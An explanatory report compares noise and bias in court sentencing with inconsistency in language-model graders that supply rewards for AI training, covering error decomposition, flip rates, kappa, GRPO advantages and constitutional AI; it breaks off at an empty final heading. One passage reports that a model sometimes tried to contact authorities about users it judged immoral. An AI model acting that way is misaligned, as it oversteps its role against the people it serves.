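# Inconsistent decisions in courts and in AI models that grade AI training

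## What inconsistent decisions are and how they are measured

Decisions are inconsistent when the outcome of a case depends partly on who decides it or when. The problem has been documented longest in courts. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical files to fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked each for a sentence. In the first file, an extortion and racketeering case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

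AI developers use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to grade the answers of other language models, and these grades can also be inconsistent. The grades often serve as the reward in training, which is the number that training is designed to increase. Researchers usually call a model that does this grading an "LLM judge", but this report calls it a "model grader" to distinguish it from a human judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same answers fifty times each on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an answer that got an 8 on one run could easily get a 9 on the next.

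People disagree about how much inconsistency matters. Some consider it a harm in itself, because two people in the same position get different treatment. Others think the errors that all adjudicators share do more damage, because averaging or repeating decisions doesn't remove them. Testing these views against each other requires measures that work for both courts and AI graders, and most of those measures rely on the distinction between bias and noise.

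### Bias and noise

Noise is unwanted variation in decisions that should be the same. Bias, in this sense, is error in a constant direction, whether or not prejudice causes it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams of five friends who share a rifle at a shooting arcade. If a team's five shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and an onlooker can predict roughly where a sixth shot would go. If the shots scatter, the team is noisy.

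Variation between decisions counts as noise only if it is unwanted. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist says that nobody wants all film reviewers to agree. Noise is a fault when an organisation makes many decisions through interchangeable people and wants those decisions to be consistent.

A short piece of algebra relates the two. Let *t* be the correct decision in a case, *x* the decision that one adjudicator gives, and *m* the average over all adjudicators. The error *x − t* is the sum of (*m − t*), which is the same for everyone, and (*x − m*), which differs from one adjudicator to the next. Square the sum and average it over adjudicators, and the cross-term drops out, because deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is:

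mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average decision minus the right one (*m − t*), and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months and two judges give 20 and 40 months. Their errors are −4 and +16, so the mean squared error is (16 + 256) / 2 = 136. The average sentence is 30 months, so the bias is 6 and the noise is 10. The squares of the bias and the noise add up to the mean squared error, 36 + 100 = 136.

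Kahneman takes the identity to mean that bias and noise are equivalent kinds of error, and he suspects that noise is the larger of the two in many settings. Testing that suspicion requires data, because the identity holds whichever is larger. The equivalence also depends on squaring the errors, which makes an error of 16 months count sixteen times as much as an error of 4 months. It is debatable whether the harm of a wrong sentence grows that way.

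An organisation can measure its noise even while its members disagree about the right answer, because only the bias term requires knowing it. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, the organisation gives the same realistic problem to a set of people who do the same job and looks at how much their answers vary. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual difference was close to 55 percent. Noise exists only across a set of decisions, whereas bias can be visible in a single one, such as when an employer rejects a candidate because she is a woman.

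*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide a case differently. Error is the share of decisions that conflict with what the law requires. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law requires no single result. Two judges can disagree in such cases without either making a mistake, and Fischman also points out that judges who agree perfectly may all be wrong.

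### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise has more than one source, and the remedies differ, so it helps to divide it. Take two judges who each sentence the same two offenders, with the terms in months:

| | Case A | Case B | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Judge 2 | 40 | 34 | 37 |
| Case average | 30 | 32 | 31 |

In case A, each sentence is 10 months from the case average, so the variance is 100. In case B, each is 2 months away, so the variance is 4. The average within-case variance, 52, is the square of the small court's noise.

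Part of it arises because judge 2 is harsher overall. The judges' averages, 25 and 37, are each 6 months from the overall average of 31, so this part, called level noise, is the square of 6, or 36. If the judges differed only in harshness, judge 1's sentences would be 6 months below the average for each case, at 24 and 26. The actual sentences are 20 and 30, which are off by 4 months in opposite directions, and judge 2's are off by the same amount. The square of 4 is 16, and this part is called pattern noise. It arises because the judges rank the cases differently, with judge 1 treating B as the worse case and judge 2 treating A as worse. The two parts sum to 52.

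A rule requiring judge 2 to take 12 months off every sentence would remove the level noise but leave the pattern noise unchanged. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports a similar split for real judges. The study analysed the answers of 208 federal judges from across the United States to sixteen invented cases. Of the variance in prison terms, 45 percent came from the cases, 21 percent from the overall severity of the judge, and 34 percent from interactions, most of them between a particular judge and a particular feature of the case, such as whether the crime was fraud or bank robbery.

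The third kind is occasion noise, the variation in one adjudicator's decisions from one time to the next. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The table above cannot show occasion noise because it has only one decision per judge and case. Judge 1 may hold a settled view that case A deserves 20 months, or may have been in a lenient mood that morning and would have said 28 in the afternoon. The effect of a passing mood therefore gets counted as pattern noise, or as level noise if the mood affected the whole session.

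Clancy and colleagues illustrate the point with made-up figures for three judges who sentence an identical case three times. Judge X gives 3, 4 and 2 years, judge Y gives 5 every time, and judge Z gives 4, 6 and 2. The total variance is about 1.8, of which 0.7 comes from lasting differences between the judges and 1.1 from changes within judges, called occasion noise. An observer who saw only the third round (2, 5 and 2 years) would find a variance of 2 and could not divide it into these parts. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that their own survey had only one round, so it can't separate any occasion noise from other variation.

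### Two ways of measuring noise in courts

Partridge and Eldridge gave many judges the same files, which is the more direct of two designs. Before 1974, studies had compared the sentences of different judges in different cases, and researchers had to use statistics to work out whether a gap came from the judges or from the cases. When the files are identical, the gap can't come from the cases. The judges received thirty presentence reports (the background reports that probation officers write for the court), five a week for six weeks. Twenty were real reports, chosen to resemble the courts' ordinary cases, with names, places and dates changed.

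The study's main weakness is that the judges were sentencing from files, with no real punishment at stake. Partridge and Eldridge called this the "paper defendant" problem. The judges never met the offender, but a good or bad impression in person would probably have moved most of their sentences in the same direction, without changing the spread. Partridge and Eldridge worried more that judges decide less carefully when nothing is at stake, which could exaggerate disagreement. As a check, they looked only at judges with at least five years on the bench and only at familiar types of crime, and found much the same spread. The study may also have understated disagreement, because different probation officers normally write up similar offenders differently, whereas these judges all read the same file.

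Later critics, whose objections Fischman collects, argued that a judge who fills in a questionnaire hears no advocates, writes no opinion, and need not think about how the decision will affect anyone. Most studies of this type also ask each judge to decide each case only once, so they cannot measure how much a judge's decisions on the same case vary. Partridge and Eldridge excluded such variation from their definition of disparity.

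The other design uses real decisions. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge receives the same mix of cases apart from luck, so a lasting gap between two judges' averages must come from the judges. This inference fails if a clerk steers certain cases to certain judges. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, an organisation that compiles US court records, compares the median sentence of each of 873 judges with those of colleagues in the same courthouse, using 301,326 sentences from 2016 to 2020.

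Even when cases are assigned perfectly at random, comparing judges' average sentences can detect level noise but not pattern noise. Suppose judge 1 had given 20 and 40 months in the two cases and judge 2 had given 40 and 20. Both would average 30 months, so the comparison would show no difference, although switching judges would have doubled or halved each offender's sentence.

Fischman calculates how much can be learned about judges' disagreement from their averages alone when decisions are yes-or-no. Two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time may agree in every case or in none. In general, if two judges say yes at rates *p* and *q*, the share of cases on which they would disagree is at least |*p − q*| and at most the smaller of *p + q* and 2 − *p − q*. For example, from 2000 to 2009, US Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the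 time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. From those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere between 33 and 91 percent of cases. Because both justices voted on the same cases, we know they disagreed in 41 percent.

That result is much closer to the floor than to the ceiling, but Fischman warns against assuming this will always be so. The floor equals the true rate of disagreement only if one judge says yes in every case where the other does, which is implausible over a broad docket. Dividing the cases by type, for example asylum claims by country of origin, can narrow the range between floor and ceiling. Most caseload studies report only the gap between judges' rates, which is best read as the minimum amount of disagreement. Studies that give judges the same file measure all of the disagreement, but under conditions that may distort it.

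### Model graders

In pointwise grading, a grader reads one answer and gives it a score, or a pass or fail. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The method affects which kinds of noise can arise. A pointwise grader can score everything low, as a harsh judge would, so two graders can differ in their overall level of scoring. Harshness has little effect when a grader must choose between two answers, but comparing them introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the comparison.

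Occasion noise, which is hard to observe in courts, is easy to observe in AI graders. A judge asked to sentence the same case twice may remember the first decision, but an AI grader starts each run with no memory of the last. Its output varies because the software picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Researchers can repeat the same grading as many times as their budget allows.

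The simplest summary of such repeats is the flip rate, the share of verdicts on one item that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of runs)

If a grader prefers answer A in 43 of 50 runs, its flip rate is 14 percent. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 percent. The second quantity corresponds to Fischman's inconsistency between judges. Comparing a grader's flip rate with a court's disagreement rate without converting it first makes the grader look more consistent than it is.

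The usual measure of consistency over a whole set of items is test-retest reliability, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) define in *Reliability without Validity* as a grader's agreement with itself across independent evaluations of the same items. They warn that a grader that always picked the first of two answers would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, and the position flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict then changes.

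Repeating a grading run with everything held fixed also fails to reveal prompt sensitivity, which is change in a grader's verdict when someone rewords its instructions without altering their meaning. Yagubyan treats the wording of the instructions and the choice of grading model as separate sources of unreliability, on top of variation between runs. Rewording the prompt is more like giving a court case to a different judge than like having the same judge decide it in a different mood.

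Raw agreement has a further defect, because two raters can agree often by luck. If two graders each pass 80 percent of answers and do so independently, they will both pass 64 percent and both fail 4 percent, and thus agree on 68 percent of answers without any shared standard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each verdict. If the two graders agree on 80 percent of answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

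Researchers use kappa to measure agreement between two graders and between a grader and human labels. A low kappa between two graders indicates inconsistency, but a low kappa between a grader and human labels may come from the grader's bias, its noise, or disagreement among the people who wrote the labels.

### From grades to reward

The grade of a single answer matters less to a training run than how the training process uses it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the standard version, a grader marked each criterion true or false, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights.

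To learn from these rewards they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It begins with the model in training writing a group of answers to one question: eight in the work of Zhang and colleagues, sixty-four in *DeepSeekMath*. A grader or other scoring program gives each answer a reward *r*. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

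A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The result, *A*, is the answer's advantage. The program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes.

Zhang and colleagues mention a group in which six answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263. The answers that earned 0.8 each get an advantage of +0.47, the one that earned 0.6 gets −0.28, and the one that earned 0 gets −2.56. The answer that earned 0.6 becomes less probable even though it met more than half of its weighted criteria, because its score is below the group's mean.

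Each advantage depends only on how an answer's reward compares with the others in its group. If a grader marks every answer 0.1 too low, the mean also falls by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Uniform harshness, the level noise that is prominent in comparisons of judges, therefore has no effect within a group. Errors that affect only some of the answers do change the advantages. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

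The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With pass-or-fail rewards, each pass has an advantage of +1 when four of eight answers pass. A lone pass among seven failures has an advantage of +2.65, whether or not the grader was right to pass it.

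For pass-or-fail grading one number summarises how well a grader separates good answers from bad. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call it *J*, after Youden's index in statistics:

J = (share of good answers passed) − (share of bad answers passed)

Equivalently, *J* is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the share of good answers the grader fails and the share of bad answers it passes. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. A grader that passes good and bad answers equally often has a *J* of 0, however strict or lenient it is. *J* is negative when bad answers pass more often than good ones. A grader that passes 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones has a *J* of 0.6, and so does a much stricter grader that passes 65 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones.

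If GRPO uses a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward for good or bad answers is the share of them that pass, so the difference between the two averages is the index *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the expected difference in advantage between a good and a bad answer *J*/σ. In the analysis of Rad and colleagues, the sign of *J* determines whether training improves the model.

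But *J* is an average over many answers, so it doesn't measure consistency. The grader that passes 30 percent of bad answers may make resampled errors, meaning that every bad answer has a 30 percent chance of passing on each run. Or it may make persistent errors, meaning that the same 30 percent of bad answers, such as those written in a confident tone, pass on every run. *J* is the same in both cases if good answers are treated alike. On bad answers, a grader with resampled errors has poor test-retest reliability, while one with persistent errors has perfect reliability. Running the grader eleven times and taking the majority verdict would reduce only the resampled errors.

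## The view that inconsistency is a harm in itself

Marvin Frankel taught law before he became a federal trial judge in New York in November 1965, and within a week or two he had to sentence someone. Frankel (1986) recalled that he had no training for it and that almost none of his colleagues were better equipped. The law on bank robbery allowed any term up to 25 years, and he soon concluded that the sentence within that range depended more on the judge than on the robber.

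Frankel's book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973) criticized the whole sentencing system on this ground. He understood the rule of law to require impersonal rules that apply to everyone and bind judges too. Sentencing judges had fewer such rules than judges setting damages for a bent fender or a spoiled shipment of potatoes. For Frankel, a system in which the same defendant could get widely different sentences from different judges was "the antithesis of a system of law".

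The complaint that sentences are inconsistent is separate from the complaint that they are too long. Frankel made both, and called the United States the world's cruelest nation for how many people it imprisoned and for how long. But *Marvin Frankel's Mistakes and the Need to Rethink Federal Sentencing* (Adelman and Deitrich, 2008) points out that he deliberately left harshness out of his proposals. In 1993 he said that if he had to choose, he would take "less disparity, even with legislatively decreed harshness". In terms of the error identity, he would accept more bias to reduce noise. Only someone who thinks unequal treatment is wrong in itself, and not just a source of mistaken sentences, would make that trade.

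Frankel proposed a permanent commission that would study sentencing and write guidelines, subject to the legislature's approval. He imagined a detailed chart with numerical grades wherever possible, and he expected computers to help. Two people convicted of the same crime could still get different sentences, because judges would still weigh the offender's individual characteristics. But the weights would come from the guidelines instead of varying with what he called "judicial tastes". Congress adopted the idea for the federal courts in 1984.

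Adelman and Deitrich, a federal judge and his law clerk, object that Frankel offered no data. The closest he came to citing an actual sentence was a story about a "Judge X", who had decided on four years but made it five after the defendant read out a long attack on the judge and the court at the hearing. Adelman and Deitrich doubt that the increase was arbitrary, since the later federal guidelines typically added nearly 30 percent to the sentence of a defendant who failed to accept responsibility. But Frankel did not object to the size of the increase. A defendant can know about the guidelines' penalty beforehand and every judge has to consider it, whereas the extra year in the story depended on how Judge X reacted to an insult.

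### The argument of *Noise*

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, told the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that he and his co-authors would like someone to put up a statue of Frankel. He shares Frankel's view that it is unfair for a person's fate to depend on luck in the choice of decision-maker. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), which Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management professor Olivier Sibony, adds an argument that Frankel did not make: noisy decisions contain mistakes, and the mistakes add up.

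The second reason rests on the error identity, in which bias and noise count "in exactly the same manner", as Sibony and Sunstein put it in their summary of the book. An organisation can therefore make its decisions more accurate without knowing what the right decisions are. In the earlier example, two judges give 20 and 40 months when the right sentence is 24. If both move to their average of 30, which they can do without knowing that 24 is right, the bias is still 6 months, but the noise disappears and the mean squared error falls from 136 to 36.

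Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* that random errors do harm even when they cancel out on average. If an insurer overprices one policy and underprices another by the same amount, its average price is right, but it may lose the first customer to a competitor and lose money on the second one's claims. Similarly, if some of a company's recruiters favour men and others favour women, its hiring may be unbiased overall and still include many bad choices. The review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books applies the point to two offenders who each deserve five years in prison, one of whom gets three and the other seven. The errors cancel in the total number of years served, but one offender still serves two years too few and the other two years too many.

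The third part of the argument is that a noise audit can be done without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to looking at a shooting target from behind, where only the scatter of the holes is visible. Scatter can also reveal error. Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. By the same reasoning, if a yes-or-no question always has a right answer and two adjudicators disagree in 30 percent of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 15 percent.

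### Principles that depend on the reader

*Noise* treats algorithms as free of the problem, though possibly biased. Sunstein said on Big Brains that algorithms "spit out the same answer every time". That is true of a fixed formula, but AI developers now use language models to apply rules written in ordinary English. These models can give different answers from one run to the next, and they also have to interpret the rules.

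Luxi He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that this second problem is serious. Their main example is constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced. Developers write a list of principles, called the "constitution". In the first phase, a model answers a harmful request, a copy of the model criticises the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises it. The developers then train a model on the revisions. In the second phase, a grader picks whichever of two answers better follows a randomly chosen principle, and its choices guide further training.

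A grader, like a court, has to interpret general principles. "Minimize harm" could cover only physical injury, or it could also cover hurt feelings and damaged reputations. If a grader uses the narrow reading for one pair of answers and the broad reading for the next, the trained model learns from a mixture of the two, even though the wording of the constitution hasn't changed.

Law has the same difficulty, but its institutions narrow the range of readings, partly by working on the text of the rules. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. Legislatures amend laws that courts find hard to apply, and the records of their debates help courts work out what a provision was for. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and under one traditional canon, neither of two truly contradictory provisions has any effect. In constitutional AI, He and colleagues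 found no counterpart to these mechanisms. Under one published principle, the grader must choose the "most worthwhile" response, without further guidance. Other principles conflict, such as the instruction to be as helpful as possible and the instructions to be safe.

Other institutions constrain the judge who applies the text. Judges must follow precedent, and when rules conflict, they must apply the one that ranks higher in the hierarchy of laws. They also follow canons of interpretation when they read general words or find a gap in a list. Appeal courts can correct a judge who departs from accepted methods. In the training methods that He and colleagues examined, no one tells the grader which reading to use or reviews the one it used.

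The consequences may reach users. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities when it judged a user's conduct to be "egregiously immoral". In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues give the example of a user who fakes clinical trial results, which the model might report to the US drug regulator. They suggest that such reports could come from a principle favouring responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", which, on a broad reading, supports reporting the user. The longer paper acknowledges that a causal link is hard to draw.

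If interpretation matters this much, agreeing on the text settles less than it appears to. In one Anthropic project, about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a constitution and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Two developers could adopt that list word for word, use different graders, and get models that behave differently. This is close to Frankel's complaint that a statute allowing anything from 0 to 25 years leaves the decision to whoever applies it.

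But Frankel's argument from fairness does not fully apply to AI training, because an answer that gets a low grade, unlike a defendant who gets the longer of two possible sentences, is not a person who can be wronged by unequal treatment. The remaining concerns are about results and whether the public can tell what a model has learned to do. He et al. also do not treat all ambiguity as a fault. Broad standards adapt better than rigid rules to situations that nobody foresaw, and in their view the risk comes from using such standards without institutions to guard against misreading.

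To measure the problem, they take a set of interpreters whose readings rest on the text, have some legal or practical rationale, and contain no contradictions. For each scenario they calculate the entropy of the interpreters' verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict *y*. With logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 when five interpreters agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. Like a noise audit, the calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer. A high value suggests that the rule is unclear, since all the interpreters are reasonable.

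### The choice of yardstick

Critics of *Noise* have attacked both its evidence and its mathematics. In *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that capricious judgment deserves a book, but he faults Kahneman and his coauthors for relying uncritically on weak psychological studies and for seeming unaware of earlier work on variation in statistics and economics. This criticism affects their claims about how much noise there is and what causes it, but not their algebra.

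The algebra depends on squaring the errors, and a different yardstick can give a different verdict. The reviewer in Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) asks how it can be better for everyone to settle on the same wrong answer than to have a spread of answers that probably includes the right one. The two judges show when it is better and when it isn't. The right sentence is again 24 months:

| Measure of error | Sentences of 20 and 40 months | Both sentences 30 months |
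|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 136 | 36 |
| Mean distance from the right sentence | 10 months | 6 months |
| Sentences more than 5 months off | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Moving both sentences to their average helps on the first two measures and hurts on the third. It helps on the second only because one judge was too harsh and the other too lenient. If the right sentence were 10 months, the mean distance from it would be 20 months whether the judges gave 20 and 40 or both gave 30, so the noise would add nothing to the error.

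Prospect also emphasizes the book's concession that errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. Asymmetry alone does not defeat the argument. Moving decisions to their average cannot increase the total harm as long as each further unit of error, in either direction, does at least as much harm as the one before. This holds even if a month too many is three times as bad as a month too few. The argument can fail when the harm jumps at a threshold, as in the book's example of estimating an elevator's maximum load. Suppose two elevators can each carry 1,000 kg, and their engineers estimate 900 kg and 1,300 kg. Only the second elevator is dangerous, but if both engineers adopt the average, 1,100 kg, both elevators are dangerous.

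A more damaging concession is that "the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error requires a true value. Sentencing, the authors' leading example, seems to be such a judgment. If no sentence is the true one, nobody can show that reducing noise makes sentences more accurate. The case against noise in sentencing must then rest on fairness, as Frankel's did, and the Prospect reviewer accepts that varied sentences would still be unfair. The lack of a true answer arguably makes the unfairness worse, because a judge who gives the longer sentence can't tell the offender that the facts required it when a colleague would have given half as much on the same facts.

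### Variation with good reasons behind it

Some variation is justified because cases differ. Frankel and *Noise* both accept this, and object instead to different decisions in the same case. The differences between cases are a stronger objection to numerical sentencing charts, which are meant to reduce inconsistency. Adelman and Deitrich argue that sentencing is largely a moral decision, that an almost unlimited number of factors can bear on it, and that any numerical chart will put very different offenders in the same box. A chart that ignored a relevant difference would produce perfectly consistent sentences, and a noise audit would not detect the fault. Adelman and Deitrich also argue that judges need discretion to protect defendants from prosecutors, who decide which charges to bring and what pleas to offer.

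Judges may also have good reasons to disagree about the same case. In *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (2021), the judgment researchers Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth object to the term "stable pattern noise" for a judge's lasting tendency to weigh certain factors more than others. They call this tendency a judgment policy, which reflects the judge's values, training and experience. Differences between policies are often "honest differences of opinion" that deserve examination.

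Their field has a way of separating such differences from mere inconsistency. Researchers fit a regression to each person's decisions to estimate how much weight the person gives to each factor. The agreement between two people, measured as a correlation, is then roughly:

r = G × R₁ × R₂

*G* is the correlation between the two fitted policies, and each *R* measures how closely a person's decisions follow their fitted policy. In a study of sixteen insurance managers judging job applicants, *R* ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers had identical policies (*G* = 1) and the highest consistency in that study, their decisions would correlate at only 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. People who hold the same opinion can therefore disagree a great deal. Not all of the shortfall is necessarily noise, because a regression may leave out something that a person consistently considers.

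Doherty and colleagues also describe a harm of inconsistency that neither Frankel's argument nor the error equation covers. People who see someone decide similar cases differently tend to suspect self-interest or bad faith. After a bitter three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971, researchers had negotiators from both sides re-enact the talks. The negotiators were wrongly confident that they understood the other side's priorities, and their accounts of their own priorities did not closely match their decisions either. The remedy in this tradition is to show people how much weight they actually give each issue, so that they can argue about those weights.

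*Noise* gives a firmer answer for judges. "Judges should be interchangeable", Kahneman says in McKinsey Quarterly, because a court speaks for the state and not for the individual judge. On this view, a judge who sincerely believes that fraud is worse than robbery should raise that in the debate over the guidelines, but the belief is no reason for a particular defendant to serve longer. This answer is persuasive if some body can hold that debate and revise the rule. Without one, suppressing the disagreement may also hide the evidence that the rule needs revising.

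Variety can also be defended as insurance. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, an emeritus psychology professor at the University of Oregon describes planting mixed conifers along a river, because a single disease could kill a stand of only firs. Judgments that all follow one pattern carry a similar risk, and the professor adds that common minimum sentences may have made punishment more equal while filling the prisons. Variety protects a forest because the surviving trees make up for the dead ones. A lenient sentence for one defendant does nothing for another who got a harsh one, so the analogy is weak for individual justice. It is stronger for AI training, where one grader's reading of a principle can shape every answer a model later gives. A rule telling a model to refuse every request would leave little room for disagreement, and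 its entropy would be close to zero. He et al. allow for a penalty on undesirable rules, but the examples they give, such as length and readability, would not catch a short, clear rule that is wrong.

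## The view that shared error matters more than random variation

A clear rule that is wrong produces the same mistake in every case, and a noise audit will not detect it. This view holds that such errors are more serious than random variation. Osler (2008) criticised the federal sentencing guidelines by asking what uniformity is worth if it is "consistently and uniformly wrong". Lawyers made this argument long before anyone used language models as graders, but it also applies to AI training.

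### The defence of judges' discretion

The guidelines that grew out of Frankel's proposal took effect in 1987. They gave each offence a level and each offender a criminal-history category, which together pointed to a narrow range in a table, such as 30 to 37 months. *Fear of Judging* (1998), by Stith, a Yale law professor, and Cabranes, a federal appeals judge, made the best-known case against the guidelines. Stith and Cabranes wrote that judges who apply such a table "cease to judge at all" and, like Adelman and Deitrich after them, argued that no table can include everything that bears on what a person deserves.

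They also questioned what counts as disparity. Two sentences are unjustifiably different only if the cases are alike in every relevant way, and what is relevant depends on the purpose of punishment. Age may matter to a judge who wants to prevent the offender from committing more crimes, but hardly matter to one who wants to deter others. If the law does not specify which purpose to pursue, the two judges can pass different sentences without either making a mistake.

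The commission that wrote the guidelines avoided that choice by claiming to follow the average of past sentences. But Wright (1999), reviewing the book in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, agrees with Stith and Cabranes that the commission often departed from past practice. It lengthened prison terms for most violent and drug crimes, raised the penalties for white-collar crime, and ignored the effect that age, education and military service had had on sentences. Judges gave probation in almost half of all cases before the guidelines and in fewer than 15 percent afterwards, though new drug laws account for part of the fall. A change like this moves sentences in every court in the same direction. If the new level was too harsh, the guidelines added a shared error, which a measure of spread would not detect.

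Stith and Cabranes also argued that the guidelines had moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. Suppose two people each rob a bank with a gun, and the guidelines add a fixed amount to the sentence for the gun. One prosecutor reports the gun to the court, and the other leaves it out in exchange for a guilty plea. Each judge then chooses a sentence within the range for the reported facts. The robbers serve different terms for the same conduct, but the records show two judges following the same rule.

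The drafters tried to prevent this. They told judges to sentence offenders for what they had actually done, whatever the charge, and asked probation officers to establish the facts independently. *The Arc of the Pendulum* (Stith, 2008) explains why this often failed. Once the two sides had a deal, neither gained by telling the court more, and few judges wanted to investigate a deal that avoided a severe sentence. An early study based on interviews with prosecutors found that they did not fully apply the guidelines in about a third of cases. In a survey of probation officers, only 20 percent thought the facts the parties agreed on were accurate more than 80 percent of the time. These figures rest on people's accounts and opinions, but court records can't supply better ones because they omit the facts that nobody reported.

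Stith accepts that judges differ ("Disparity unquestionably exists"), but she objects that national rules risk "masking" the judge's continuing influence and the prosecutor's new power. Wright adds that predictability itself strengthened prosecutors. Before the guidelines, they could not be sure how a judge would respond to a given fact, but afterwards they could tell a defendant fairly precisely how much a guilty plea would reduce the sentence.

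Wright nevertheless rejects returning sentencing almost entirely to judges, who see one case at a time and can't coordinate punishment across a country. It is also hard to use the point about prosecutors to play down noise, because a robber who serves longer because of which prosecutor handled the case has the same complaint as one who serves longer because of which judge did. The point shows that a rule can hide noise, which is a reason to measure noise better.

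The claim that rules leave out something important is harder to answer, and it now applies to AI. The law professor Eric Posner described experiments on this in a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In a war crimes case, whether the defendant was sympathetic slightly influenced human judges but not AI models. On a question about which jurisdiction's law to apply, the models were completely consistent and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached different results. Posner suggested that this strength may also be a weakness, because law students apply rules rigidly too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. The models' consistency does not establish that they were right to ignore sympathy, because that depends on whether sympathy should affect a judge's decision.

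### What disagreement can prove

When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may be both right or both wrong. If *d* is the share of cases on which they disagree and *s* is the share on which both are wrong, their average error rate is:

e = d/2 + s

Comparing their decisions reveals *d*, but *s* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *d*. In the earlier example, where they disagree in 30 percent of cases, their average error rate could be anything from 15 to 85 percent. If they never disagree, it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

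When each case goes to only one judge, *d* is also unknown, but it is at least the difference between the judges' overall rates of ruling in favour. In an example from Fischman, one judge would rule in favour in 20 percent of cases and another in 35 percent. They must disagree in at least 15 percent of cases, so their average error rate is at least 7.5 percent.

With more judges, the minimum share of wrong decisions is calculated by assuming that the median judge's rate is correct. Fischman imagines seven judges with equal caseloads, whose rates are 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent. Their average distance from the median of 30 is 12.9 points, so at least 12.9 percent of decisions are wrong. But the median judge may not be right. If the correct rate were 60 percent, at least 27 percent of decisions would be wrong, even though the judges would disagree with one another just as much.

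Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. If every claim had one right answer, judges decided at least 20 percent of them wrongly. If the law allowed either decision in a fifth of the claims, the minimum falls to 10 percent. It falls to zero only if the law allowed either decision in at least 84 percent of them.

A court can become more accurate while becoming less consistent. Fischman describes a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way, until a third judge joins who decides every case correctly. The chance that two randomly chosen judges would disagree rises from zero to two-thirds, while the error rate falls from 100 percent to 67 percent. An administrator who cared only about consistency would dismiss the third judge. The example is deliberately extreme, and real courts have no list of correct decisions that would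 show how much error their judges share.

### A fixed error as a target for training

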